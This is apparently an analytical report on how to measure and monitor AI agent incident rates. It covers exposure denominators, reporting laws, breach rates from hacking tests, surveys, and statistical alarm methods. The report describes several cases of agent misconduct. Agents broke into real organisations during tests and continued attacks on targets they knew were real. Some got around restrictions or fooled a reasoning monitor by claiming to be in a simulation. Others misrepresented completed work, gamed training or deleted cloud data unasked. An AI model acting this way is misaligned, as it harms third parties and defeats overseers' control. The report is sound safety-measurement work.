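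Growth in users understates growth in tasks, while growth in tokens overstates it, so together they can give a range. If users doubled and tokens rose tenfold, the number of tasks probably grew between twofold and tenfold. A twelvefold rise in reported incidents would then be too large for growth in use to explain, which would point to more dangerous agents or better reporting. If reported incidents rose only fourfold, we couldn't tell whether incidents per task had risen or fallen.

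No public proxy for agent activity covers what companies do internally. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that did not add to the number of Codex customers or to any download count.

### What the law collects

California solved this problem for self-driving cars by requiring annual mileage reports as well as crash reports. Broader AI laws require incident reports but, according to Mengesha and colleagues, not figures on how much the systems are used.

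| Rule | Who must act | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Reports of serious incidents to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitoring of systems after release |
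| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Reports of catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as SB 53 |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a package of EU amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 72 and 73 will therefore probably yield little data before those dates.

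Article 72 comes closest to covering exposure. It obliges providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, and Measure 3.5 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains a similar commitment. Providers would struggle to do this well without knowing how much people use their systems. But neither text specifies a method of analysis, so two providers could count use in different units and both comply.

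The incident reports will not provide a usable public numerator either. In the EU they go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine or publish them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require public disclosure. The reporting thresholds are also high. These rules probably would not have covered the PocketOS deletion, because losing a car rental firm's bookings for a weekend is far from a catastrophe and a coding agent is unlikely to count as a high-risk system. The Hugging Face break-in looks much more like an event SB 53 would cover.

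### What a report should contain

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators would need to find the cause of an incident. They divide causes into system factors (such as training data or the developer's standing instructions to the model), contextual factors (such as a vague task or excessive access to tools), and cognitive errors, in which the agent misreads a situation or chooses badly. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. They distinguish what an incident report should include from what companies should keep and hand over on request.

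An investigator with the agent's logs and the details of Railway's interface could explain the PocketOS deletion fairly well, but would still not know whether it was one bad outcome in a thousand such commands or in ten million.

A minimal exposure report would supply that number. Each quarter, a company would state how many tasks its agent carried out, how many at-risk actions of each main kind it took, how many of those a person approved and how many a safeguard blocked. The company would separate the figures for customers' work, internal work and tests, define a task, and note any change to that definition. The part on deletions for one coding agent might look like this, with invented figures.

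| One quarter | Customers' work | Internal work | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 million | 2 million | 3 million |
| Attempts to delete live data | 200,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Approved by a person | 150,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Blocked by a safeguard | 900 | 30 | 3 |
| Unwanted deletions | 12 | 1 | 2 |

For customers, this comes to 60 unwanted deletions per million attempts and 0.3 per million tasks. Tests should never reach live data, so the five attempts in the last column would matter however many tests the company ran.

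Companies may object that usage totals are commercial secrets. They could keep the totals private by publishing an index of tasks instead, with the first quarter set at 100, much as Johnston and colleagues showed growth in Codex users relative to August 2025. If the index rises from 100 to 180 while incidents rise from 20 to 27, incidents per task have fallen by a quarter. An index would not let anyone compare companies or combine their figures, because that requires the totals.

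Also, no single company could fill in the whole table. A developer sees the delete command but often can't tell whether the database was live, while the customer knows that but may not know which model sent the command. Matching their records requires a task identifier that appears in both sets of logs. Anthropic lists reliably linking API calls into sessions among the problems the industry still has to solve.

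## What incident rates have been measured so far?

The best-documented rates come from tests of agents' hacking skills. Organisations that run these tests log every run, so they can search the logs for incidents and count the runs.

### Rates from hacking tests

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched the logs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of them. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, and the other two each hit a different one.

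Counting the three organisations breached in 141,006 runs gives a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, or one in 47,002, the figure that Live in the Future's *141,006 Test Sessions. 3 Escaped Agents* (2026) publicised. Counting the six runs involved gives 4.3 per 100,000, or one in 23,501. Four of those runs were against one organisation and used the same model and the same test, in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company, so they are closer to one failure than to four. If the three breaches count as independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the rate by organisation is 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000.

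In August, Anthropic found a fourth breach in logs that its July search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed it in January. The July search had found at most three-quarters of the company's breaches, even though Anthropic had complete logs and a strong reason to look.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking, and logs of subagents (agents that another agent launches). A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four breaches and nothing else as severe.

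Four breaches in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, about 2,600 times lower than one in 47,002. Almost all of the difference comes from the denominators, and neither fits the accident well. The breaches happened when a test told the model that it had no internet access but a configuration error had left the connection open. The relevant denominator is the number of runs with both conditions, which may be far lower than 141,006. If there were 1,000 such runs, the seven that led to the four breaches would give a rate of 0.7%.

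The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a much higher figure. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Staff had run one hacking challenge there 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
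|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |

These intervals are too narrow because they treat the runs as independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up, and agents in later runs found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

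AISI's 8.2% is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's 2.1 per 100,000, but Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI counted attempts. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so most of the ten runs it counted were near misses. It also deliberately opened the internet connection in every run and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

The denominator of 122 covers only the evaluation that went wrong, because AISI chose it after the problem was detected. If AISI had run 10,000 other tests without incident, the share would be 0.1%. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations, which could provide a fairer denominator but might also uncover more incidents.

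### Why test rates don't carry over to ordinary use

An incident of this kind requires an agent to meet a hazard, to act badly when it does, and to get past whatever safeguards are in place. Roughly, then,

incidents per task = share of tasks with the hazard × share of those in which the agent acts badly × share of bad actions that no safeguard stops

Hacking tests change all three shares. The hazard is common in them because the task is to break into something. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions also set no limits on where the model could look. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Few customers ask an agent to attack a network, and even fewer ask it to attack one that it can't enter by the permitted route.

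Anthropic estimated how often models act harmfully once they encounter the hazard by simulating the breach by Mythos 5. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. These percentages are compatible with the rate of one in 47,002 because every simulated attempt exposed the model to the hazard, while very few of the 141,006 runs did. They are uncertain estimates of real behaviour because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

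A single run can also give a wrong impression of a model's tendencies. In one of the July breaches, an internal research model stopped on its own once it realised its target was real, and Anthropic first took this as a hopeful sign. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same log, the model continued the attack in most cases.

The third share differs because both organisations tested models without the protections that customers get. Anthropic found that the filters shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three July breaches, and the automatic checks in Claude Code would have blocked two. A separate monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the breach by Mythos 5 because it also accepted the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation.

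Suppose an agent acts badly in 30% of tasks that present a comparable hazard. The 30% is the only figure in this example based on any measurement. If one ordinary task in a million presents such a hazard and safeguards miss one bad action in ten, the incident rate is 0.03 per million tasks. If one task in a thousand presents it, the rate is 30 per million.

Live in the Future skipped this step in its main calculation. It applied the rate of one in 47,002 to 100,000 agent sessions a day to get 777 escapes a year, and to 10 million sessions a day to get about 78,000. The site warned that ordinary work might be 100 times safer, but that factor is a guess as well. The calculation also treats a test run and a customer's session as equal amounts of activity. Anthropic's seven runs each took 10 to 34 hours of active work, whereas a typical Claude Code session has about four turns.

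Test rates probably overstate how often agents break into strangers' systems in ordinary use, and they may not help predict other harms at all. Hacking tests don't give agents a customer database they could delete or a payment card they could charge, but ordinary users often give them both.

### Rates from realistic use

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes unwanted actions that OpenAI found in its own staff's work with agents. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods got around restrictions in ways that OpenAI's tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, and then restored limited access. The paper doesn't report how many sessions the cases came from, so it gives no incident rate.

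OpenAI also replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and all those they missed were of low severity. The replay tests the monitor, but it can't show how often the model misbehaves, because OpenAI chose situations in which it already had. OpenAI says it monitors all sessions in full for GPT-6 Astra, its latest flagship, so it should be able to count both the unwanted actions and the sessions.

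A more promising method starts from a representative sample of real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the team graded its real conversations the same way and compared the rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

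The forecasts generally came within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model games its training. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that respond differently. They estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

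Assuming that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those are the cases that matter for early warning, though 8 of 11 is not far from what chance could produce.

These rates measure misbehaviour in chat and can't substitute for rates of agent incidents. The team left out Codex, business accounts and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. When OpenAI simulated the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the results for chat and coding work differed. In ChatGPT, the new model misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did. As a coding agent inside OpenAI, it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as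 deleting cloud data without asking.

The coding simulation also needed simulated tools, because an agent's next step depends on what its last command did. To test how realistic they were, OpenAI gave a model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulation were perfectly realistic. Monitoring of real internal work found an increase of similar size to the simulated one, which is better evidence than the realism test that the increase was real.

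OpenAI calls the absolute rates low and warns against using them as a direct measure of safety outside the company. Its staff often run the model at its highest reasoning settings, which the company suspects make it more persistent. Comparing the two models on the same starting points is more trustworthy than either rate alone, because any flaw that affects both equally cancels out. An early-warning system is meant to catch increases like this one, and outsiders learned of it only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

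### From a survey to a rate

Surveys cover ordinary use, but they usually report prevalence. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 65% of organisations had had an agent incident within a year. A Poisson model can convert this into a rate if incidents happen independently and at the same average rate, μ, in every organisation. The chance that an organisation has at least one in a year is then 1 − e^(−μ), so

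μ = −ln(1 − 0.65) = −ln(0.35) ≈ 1.05 incidents per organisation per year

To get a rate per agent, we also need the number of agents. In ServiceNow's survey of UK firms, the most common answer was 100 to 999 agents. Dividing 1.05 by the two ends of that range gives about 0.01 and 0.001 incidents per agent-year, or about one incident a year for every 100 to 1,000 agents.

Each step of this can fail. The table shows what happens to the result under some plausible changes.

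| What changes | Incidents per organisation-year | Incidents per agent-year, at 100 to 999 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.05 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Organisations with an incident were twice as likely to answer the survey | 0.66 | 0.0007 to 0.007 |
| 60% of organisations average 3 incidents a year and the rest 0.22 | 1.9 | 0.002 to 0.02 |
| ServiceNow's prevalence of 88% replaces the 65% | 2.1 | 0.002 to 0.02 |

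The second row matters because a security manager who has just dealt with an incident may be more willing to answer the questionnaire. If such organisations were twice as likely to answer, the true prevalence would be 48%. The third row keeps the prevalence at 65% but lets some organisations run much riskier agents than others. An organisation with one incident and an organisation with ten both answer yes, so uneven risk raises the true average number of incidents per organisation without changing the survey result.

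Sampling error is a smaller worry. In a random sample of 400 organisations, a result of 65% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 70%, which corresponds to a μ of 0.92 to 1.2.

The number of agents is the least reliable input, because it comes from a survey of different respondents. If the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey had 10 agents each, the rate would be about 0.1 per agent-year. With 10,000 each, it would be 0.0001. The last row avoids mixing populations by taking both numbers from ServiceNow's survey, but the 88% figure is poorly documented.

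Either survey's result depends on what respondents counted as an incident. They might reasonably have included actions that a safeguard blocked, in which case the result combines incidents and near misses. Growth in the number of agents can also make the rate look too low. If a firm steadily doubled its agents over the year and reported the final number, it had only about 72% as many agent-years as that number implies, so the true rate per agent-year is about 1.4 times the rate calculated from the final number.

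The estimate is only a rough order of magnitude, perhaps useful to an insurer with nothing better. It could not show whether agents had become more dangerous, because its uncertainty is far larger than any plausible year-to-year change. A survey that asked the same organisations how many incidents and how many agents they had would make this calculation unnecessary.

### Nine destructions among 109,000 incidents

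StackGen, which sells software for managing cloud infrastructure, counted nine cases of destruction by agents among 109,000 incidents, or about one in 12,000. That is the share of incidents that involved destruction by an agent, not the chance that an agent will destroy something.

Nine of the 109,000 incidents were destructions by agents. This share does not measure how often agent tasks end in destruction, because the 109,000 are all things that had already gone wrong and include no tasks that agents completed safely. The share would be the same if the nine destructions had come from 10,000 agent tasks, which is 900 per million, or from 10 billion, which is 0.0009 per million.

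Like the OECD's share of AI news, this share changes when the rest of the total changes. It would also rise about tenfold if agents did ten times as much work just as safely.

A company could still use the number to decide how much of its incident response to devote to agents, but it is based on only nine destructions, few enough for the uncertainty to matter. If destructions occur independently, the 95% interval around nine is about 4 to 17, or 4 to 16 per 100,000 incidents.

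### An index for insurers

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate an AI incident rate comparable to road deaths per mile driven. They could not find a set of incidents with matching usage data, so they compared the growth of incidents and usage from 2023 to 2025. They divided each of several data series by its 2023 value and averaged the results into two indices, one for incidents and one for usage.

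| Index | What goes into it | Value in 2025 (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AI Incident Database entries on generative AI; OpenAI's reports of harmful content and action against it; Anthropic's account bans and reports of child abuse material; lawsuits | 3.77 |
| Usage | Monthly users of Gemini; weekly users of ChatGPT; daily ChatGPT messages; tokens processed; business spending on models, counted twice | 19.26 |
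| Incidents divided by usage | | 0.196 |

Incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years. Trout and colleagues tested this result by leaving out one or two data series at a time. With any one series missing, the ratio in 2025 stayed between 0.11 and 0.31, and it fell in 44 of the 45 combinations they tried. In the exception, the only remaining measure of incidents was the two companies' own disclosures, and the incident index rose to about 146, which they attribute partly to missing data for 2023.

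This is good evidence that usage grew faster than recorded incidents, but how far the incident rate fell is much less certain. Averaging growth factors gives most weight to whichever series grew fastest. For example, the average of 2-fold and 50-fold growth is 26-fold, while the geometric mean, which treats proportional changes evenly, is 10-fold. Token counts also tend to grow faster than the work done, and Google's counts include AI answers in ordinary web searches.

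How far the rate fell also depends on which measures of incidents and use are compared. Entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while business spending on models grew 25-fold, so the ratio of entries to spending fell by 91.3%. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by 12.5%.

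Trout and colleagues note that the incident index can be biased in either direction. As AI becomes routine, newspapers may stop covering mishaps they would once have reported, which makes the ratio fall too fast. Companies that invest in detection find more violations, which makes it fall too slowly. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting is the larger bias in the AI Incident Database, which would make that series understate the growth in incidents.

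A more basic limitation for agents is that the index ends in 2025 and most of the events in its numerator have little to do with software taking actions. For example, a banned account may belong to a fraudster whose attempt failed, and the lawsuits include copyright suits by newspapers. Most of the usage series measure consumers talking to chatbots.

The index also counts every incident equally. In the same paper, Trout and colleagues argue that the worst incidents appear to be getting worse, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If the average loss per incident had grown fivefold over the two years, an insurer would be paying as much per unit of usage as before, despite the 80% fall.

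## How soon would a rising rate be noticed?

The insurers' index compared whole years, but a warning has to come much sooner. Even with complete reports and exact usage figures, a rate based on a handful of incidents rises and falls by chance, so anyone watching it has to wait for enough incidents to show that a rise is real.

### How much a count varies by chance

Suppose an agent causes one incident per million tasks and carries out 4 million tasks a month. The average is four incidents a month, but some months will have two and others seven. If every task has the same small chance of going wrong and incidents don't set each other off, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is m, the chance of exactly n incidents is

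P(n) = e^(−m) × m^n / n!

where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. With an average of four, about 2% of months have no incidents and about 5% have eight or more. Roughly one month in twenty would therefore have at least double the usual number, even though the agent had not changed.

Press reports of self-driving incidents fit the formula well. Abraham and colleagues analysed 75 of them from a 128-month period, an average of 0.59 a month. At that average, the formula predicts that 56% of months will have none, and the actual figure was 57%.

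The formula also gives a confidence interval for the true average, based on the count. If four incidents happened, the average could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 10.2. An average below 1.1 would produce four or more incidents less than 2.5% of the time, and an average above 10.2 would produce four or fewer less than 2.5% of the time.

| Incidents counted | 95% interval for the true average | Interval as a multiple of the count |
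|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 0.3 to 2.6 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| 40 | 28.6 to 54.5 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

For counts above about 30, the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root is a good approximation of the 95% confidence interval. Because of the square root, making an estimate twice as precise takes four times as many incidents.

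These intervals assume independent incidents. If a faulty update typically makes three customers' agents fail at once, 30 incidents carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

### What a clean record can show

If an agent's incident rate is λ, the chance that it gets through n tasks without an incident is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

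e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln(20) ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

After 3 million tasks without an incident, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million, by what statisticians call the rule of three.

The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover.

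This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that no one dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, enough for about 96 deaths. They concluded that developers could not establish the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving alone.

Agents do millions of tasks much sooner than 100 cars drive millions of miles. More than 5 million people used Codex weekly in June, so one task each would have been enough to pass 3 million within a week. Finding out whether anything went wrong is much harder. If only a tenth of incidents are reported, 3 million tasks with no reported incident show only that the rate is below ten per million.

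### The cost of detecting a doubling

Detecting a rise requires comparing two periods. A common standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate has not changed and an 80% chance of an alarm if it has doubled. The 80% is the test's power. The test is one-sided, so only a rise can set it off.

Suppose agents do the same number of tasks in both periods. If the rate has not changed, each incident is equally likely to fall in either period. If the rate has doubled, the second period has on average two incidents for every one in the first, so each incident has a two-thirds chance of falling in the second. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) uses the same step to plan clinical trials.

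The comparison then comes down to how many tosses it takes to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads two-thirds of the time:

number of tosses = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.471) / (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 54

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The 0.5 and 0.471 are the standard deviations of a single toss of each coin. If the rate has doubled, about 18 of the 54 incidents will fall in the first period and 36 in the second. With one incident per million tasks, each period has to contain 18 million tasks. If people report only a tenth of incidents, each period has to contain 180 million.

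Smaller rises take far longer to detect. The table assumes one incident per million tasks before the rise.

| Rise in the rate | Incidents expected in the first period | Tasks per period, all incidents reported | Tasks per period, a tenth reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 340 | 340 million | 3.4 billion |
| 1.5-fold | 61 | 61 million | 610 million |
| 2-fold | 18 | 18 million | 180 million |
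| 3-fold | 6 | 6 million | 60 million |

The coding agent in the invented exposure report did 40 million customer tasks a quarter and made 0.3 unwanted deletions per million. At that rate, the company would need 60 million tasks to expect 18 deletions, so it would need four and a half months of records from before the change and the same from after it. If customers reported only a tenth of deletions, each period would need to be almost four years long.

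A doubling takes longer to detect in a safer agent, because incidents accumulate more slowly. At 0.1 incidents per million tasks, each period would need 180 million tasks. But about 18 extra incidents still happen before the alarm, because the second period has 36 instead of the 18 expected at the old rate. A company might tolerate 18 extra deleted folders, but it could not tolerate 18 extra break-ins on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, so counting incidents can't serve as the main warning for the worst kinds of harm.

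Detection is faster when the old rate is already well known. With many years of earlier records, a doubling shows up after about 9 million tasks instead of 18 million. Kalra and Paddock treated the death rate for human drivers as known, and cautioned that this made their results optimistic. That rate was also changing, having fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

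### Watching continuously

Most companies would check the figures every week rather than wait months to run one test, and repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by adding up small excesses over time. Each month, the analyst adds the new count to a running total and subtracts an allowance, k, which lies between the normal average and the raised average. If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero:

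new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + count − k)

An alarm goes off when the total reaches a chosen threshold. For the agent with four incidents a month, k can be set at 6 to detect a doubling to eight. If the next six months bring 4, 5, 3, 8, 7 and 9 incidents, the total after each month is 0, 0, 0, 2, 3 and 6. No single month looks alarming, but the last three raise the total enough to reach a threshold of 6.

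The threshold determines how much speed the analyst trades for false alarms. These figures come from the Poisson formula with the same agent.

| Alarm goes off when | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One month has 11 or more incidents | 29 years | 5.4 months |
| The running total reaches 6 | 31 years | 3.6 months |
| The running total reaches 3 | 3 years | 2.2 months |

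False alarms are about equally rare under the first two rules, but the running total detects a doubling of the incident rate almost two months sooner. A company that can investigate an alarm cheaply would probably choose the third rule, while a regulator that might suspend a product should prefer the second.

*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) found a similar advantage in records of escalator faults and repairs. Its chart detected a change by the 16th observation, even with a threshold set to give only about one false alarm per 3,000 observations. A chart that judged each observation separately never detected the change, even with a threshold loose enough to give one per 50.

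The allowance has to suit the size of the rise. It also has to grow with use, because an agent that does twice as many tasks should have twice as many incidents. Gomon, Nelissen and Putter (2022) warn in *CGR-CUSUM* that wrong settings can cause both false alarms and long delays. Their version, which they tried on a Dutch register of joint replacements, is meant to avoid this.

### The test that vaccine regulators use

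The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health insurers, monitors new vaccines in the United States through the health records of more than nine million people. These records show who received a vaccine as well as who fell ill, so they provide the denominator needed to calculate a rate, whereas lists of agent incidents do not.

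Its researchers began with the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed. After each batch of data, the test compares how well two explanations fit. One is that the rate is normal, and the other is that it is r times as high. With c events so far and μ expected at the normal rate, the comparison is

score = c × ln(r) − (r − 1) × μ

The researchers sound an alarm if the score rises above an upper limit, conclude that the rate has not increased if the score falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keep counting.

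The weakness is that somebody has to choose r in advance. Suppose a vaccine raises a risk by 20%, so that 120 events happen where 100 were expected. With r set at 1.2, the score is +1.9, which mildly favours an increase. With r set at 2, it is −17, which strongly favours no increase. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) recounts that the Datalink's researchers got contradictory results of this kind for a new childhood vaccine.

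Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician, solved this by letting the data determine r. His version uses the ratio of events observed to events expected, c/μ, so the score becomes

score = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated the thresholds that keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, however often the researchers look. If they wait for at least three events, and stop once the normal rate would have produced 20, the score must reach 3.29 to raise an alarm. At the point when the normal rate would have produced five events, 12 events raise an alarm with a score of 3.5, but 11 score only 2.7. Someone who tested only once, at that moment, would need ten events, so constant checking requires two more.

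With these settings, the test detects a true doubling of the incident rate 94% of the time, on average after the number of tasks that would normally produce 6.6 incidents. For an agent that normally has one incident per million tasks, that is about 6.6 million tasks. The test usually detects a tripling after about 2.5 million tasks. It misses a 1.5-fold rise about half the time, unless the company monitors for longer.

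The researchers used this method to find that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox doubled the risk of seizures compared with two separate injections. After further analyses confirmed this, the authorities changed their advice for young children.

The method suits agents less well. It assumes the normal rate is known, but few agents have a long enough record to calculate one. It also needs old data to stay fixed. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the "anchoring assumption", and companies that disclose agent incidents months late would violate it. Correcting for reporting delays improves the estimate, but the old counts can still change.

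### New models and new permissions

A baseline is only useful while the agent stays roughly the same. Between August 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI released the four ChatGPT models covered in the deployment study by Williams and colleagues, about one every two months. With four incidents a month, the running total would take 3.6 months on average to detect that one of those models was twice as dangerous, and by then OpenAI would have replaced it.

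A change in permissions, such as letting an agent merge code without approval, can affect the incident rate as much as a new model. If the analyst keeps the old baseline, a new safeguard can hide the effect of a worse model. Starting a new baseline after every change leaves too few incidents in each one to detect anything but a very large rise.

Changes in record-keeping can also make baselines unreliable. When the Datalink's researchers tested their method on old data, a newer whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the one it had replaced, the opposite of what earlier trials had suggested. Davis attributes this mostly to health insurers getting better at recording seizures over the years. Once the team adjusted for that trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk. An agent company that improves its logging while releasing a new model could wrongly conclude that the new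 model causes more incidents.

Running the old and new versions side by side solves much of this. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft does so for its cloud service, Azure. Azure once tracked the total downtime of customers' virtual machines, which grew with the service. It now tracks interruptions per 100 machine-years. When engineers deploy a new feature, they compare this rate between the machines that received it and a control group that did not. Both groups run at the same time, so publicity and growth in use affect them about equally.

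An agent company could divide its users in the same way. With one incident per million tasks and an even split, detecting a doubling takes 36 million tasks in total. If only 5% of tasks go to the new version, that version needs only about 9 million tasks, because the old one provides a very precise comparison. However, the total across both versions rises to about 170 million. A cautious release exposes fewer customers to a bad model but takes almost five times as long to identify it. Outsiders can't run this comparison, because only the company decides who gets which version.

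### Near misses as a faster signal

A rising rate can be noticed sooner when the events are more frequent. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the human death rate. The same test would take only 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

The invented exposure report contained 12 unwanted deletions of live data in a quarter, along with 900 attempts that a safeguard blocked. Suppose all 900 were also unwanted. At ten a day, the company would have 18 blocked attempts in less than two days, while 18 deletions would take four and a half months. If blocked attempts are a reliable guide to deletions, the company could notice a doubling within a week of a release.

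People in workplace safety have long disputed whether such events are reliable guides. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers have used this ratio, known as Heinrich's triangle, ever since to argue that reducing small accidents will reduce large ones.

Critics have found very different ratios elsewhere, such as 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death in confined spaces. Heinrich's original files are lost, so no one can check his figures. According to one account from 2010, fatalities in the oil and gas industry stopped falling for several years while minor accidents fell considerably, because managers focused on the minor ones.

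Some research still supports the triangle. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites statistical evidence for it in occupational accidents. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* cites several studies in which companies that analysed and acted on near misses had fewer serious accidents afterwards.

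Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on whether small and large accidents share a cause. Fewer slips on a wet floor are weak evidence that an explosion has become less likely. Similarly, a drop in invented ticket numbers would be weak evidence that an agent had become less likely to break into a company. A blocked delete command is much closer to a successful one, because the agent did the same thing in both cases and only the safeguard differed.

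Even then, the ratio can change. Of the 912 unwanted attempts in the example, the safeguard stopped 900. Suppose a new model makes the same number of attempts but gets round the safeguard more often, so that it stops only 870. Near misses fall by 3%, which looks like a slight improvement, but deletions rise from 12 to 42. This is a realistic risk, because OpenAI has already found a model that got around restrictions in ways its tests had not predicted. The company should therefore track both the total number of unwanted attempts and the share that the safeguard stopped, and should not treat a fall in blocked attempts alone as good news.

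Interruptions by users are more numerous still but harder to interpret. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do, so the rate can rise because users have become more watchful. People also interrupt an agent because they changed their minds or because it is slow. With thousands of interruptions a day, a rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still have any of these causes.

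A company can check a fast signal, such as near misses, against its own history. If near misses and incidents rose and fell together over the last ten releases, it has some reason to trust near misses for the eleventh. Companies with few incidents need a faster signal most, but they can't make this check very well.

### Rerunning the same tasks on every release

A developer can also test every new version before release on a fixed set of tasks that contain a hazard, such as a stray login token next to a live database. The developer logs every run, so reporting habits can't distort the result.

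Such a test is quick because the hazard is present in every run. If the old model does something forbidden in 10% of runs and the new one in 20%, about 160 runs of each are enough to detect the difference by the same 5% and 80% standards. If the rates are 1% and 2%, it takes about 1,800 runs of each.

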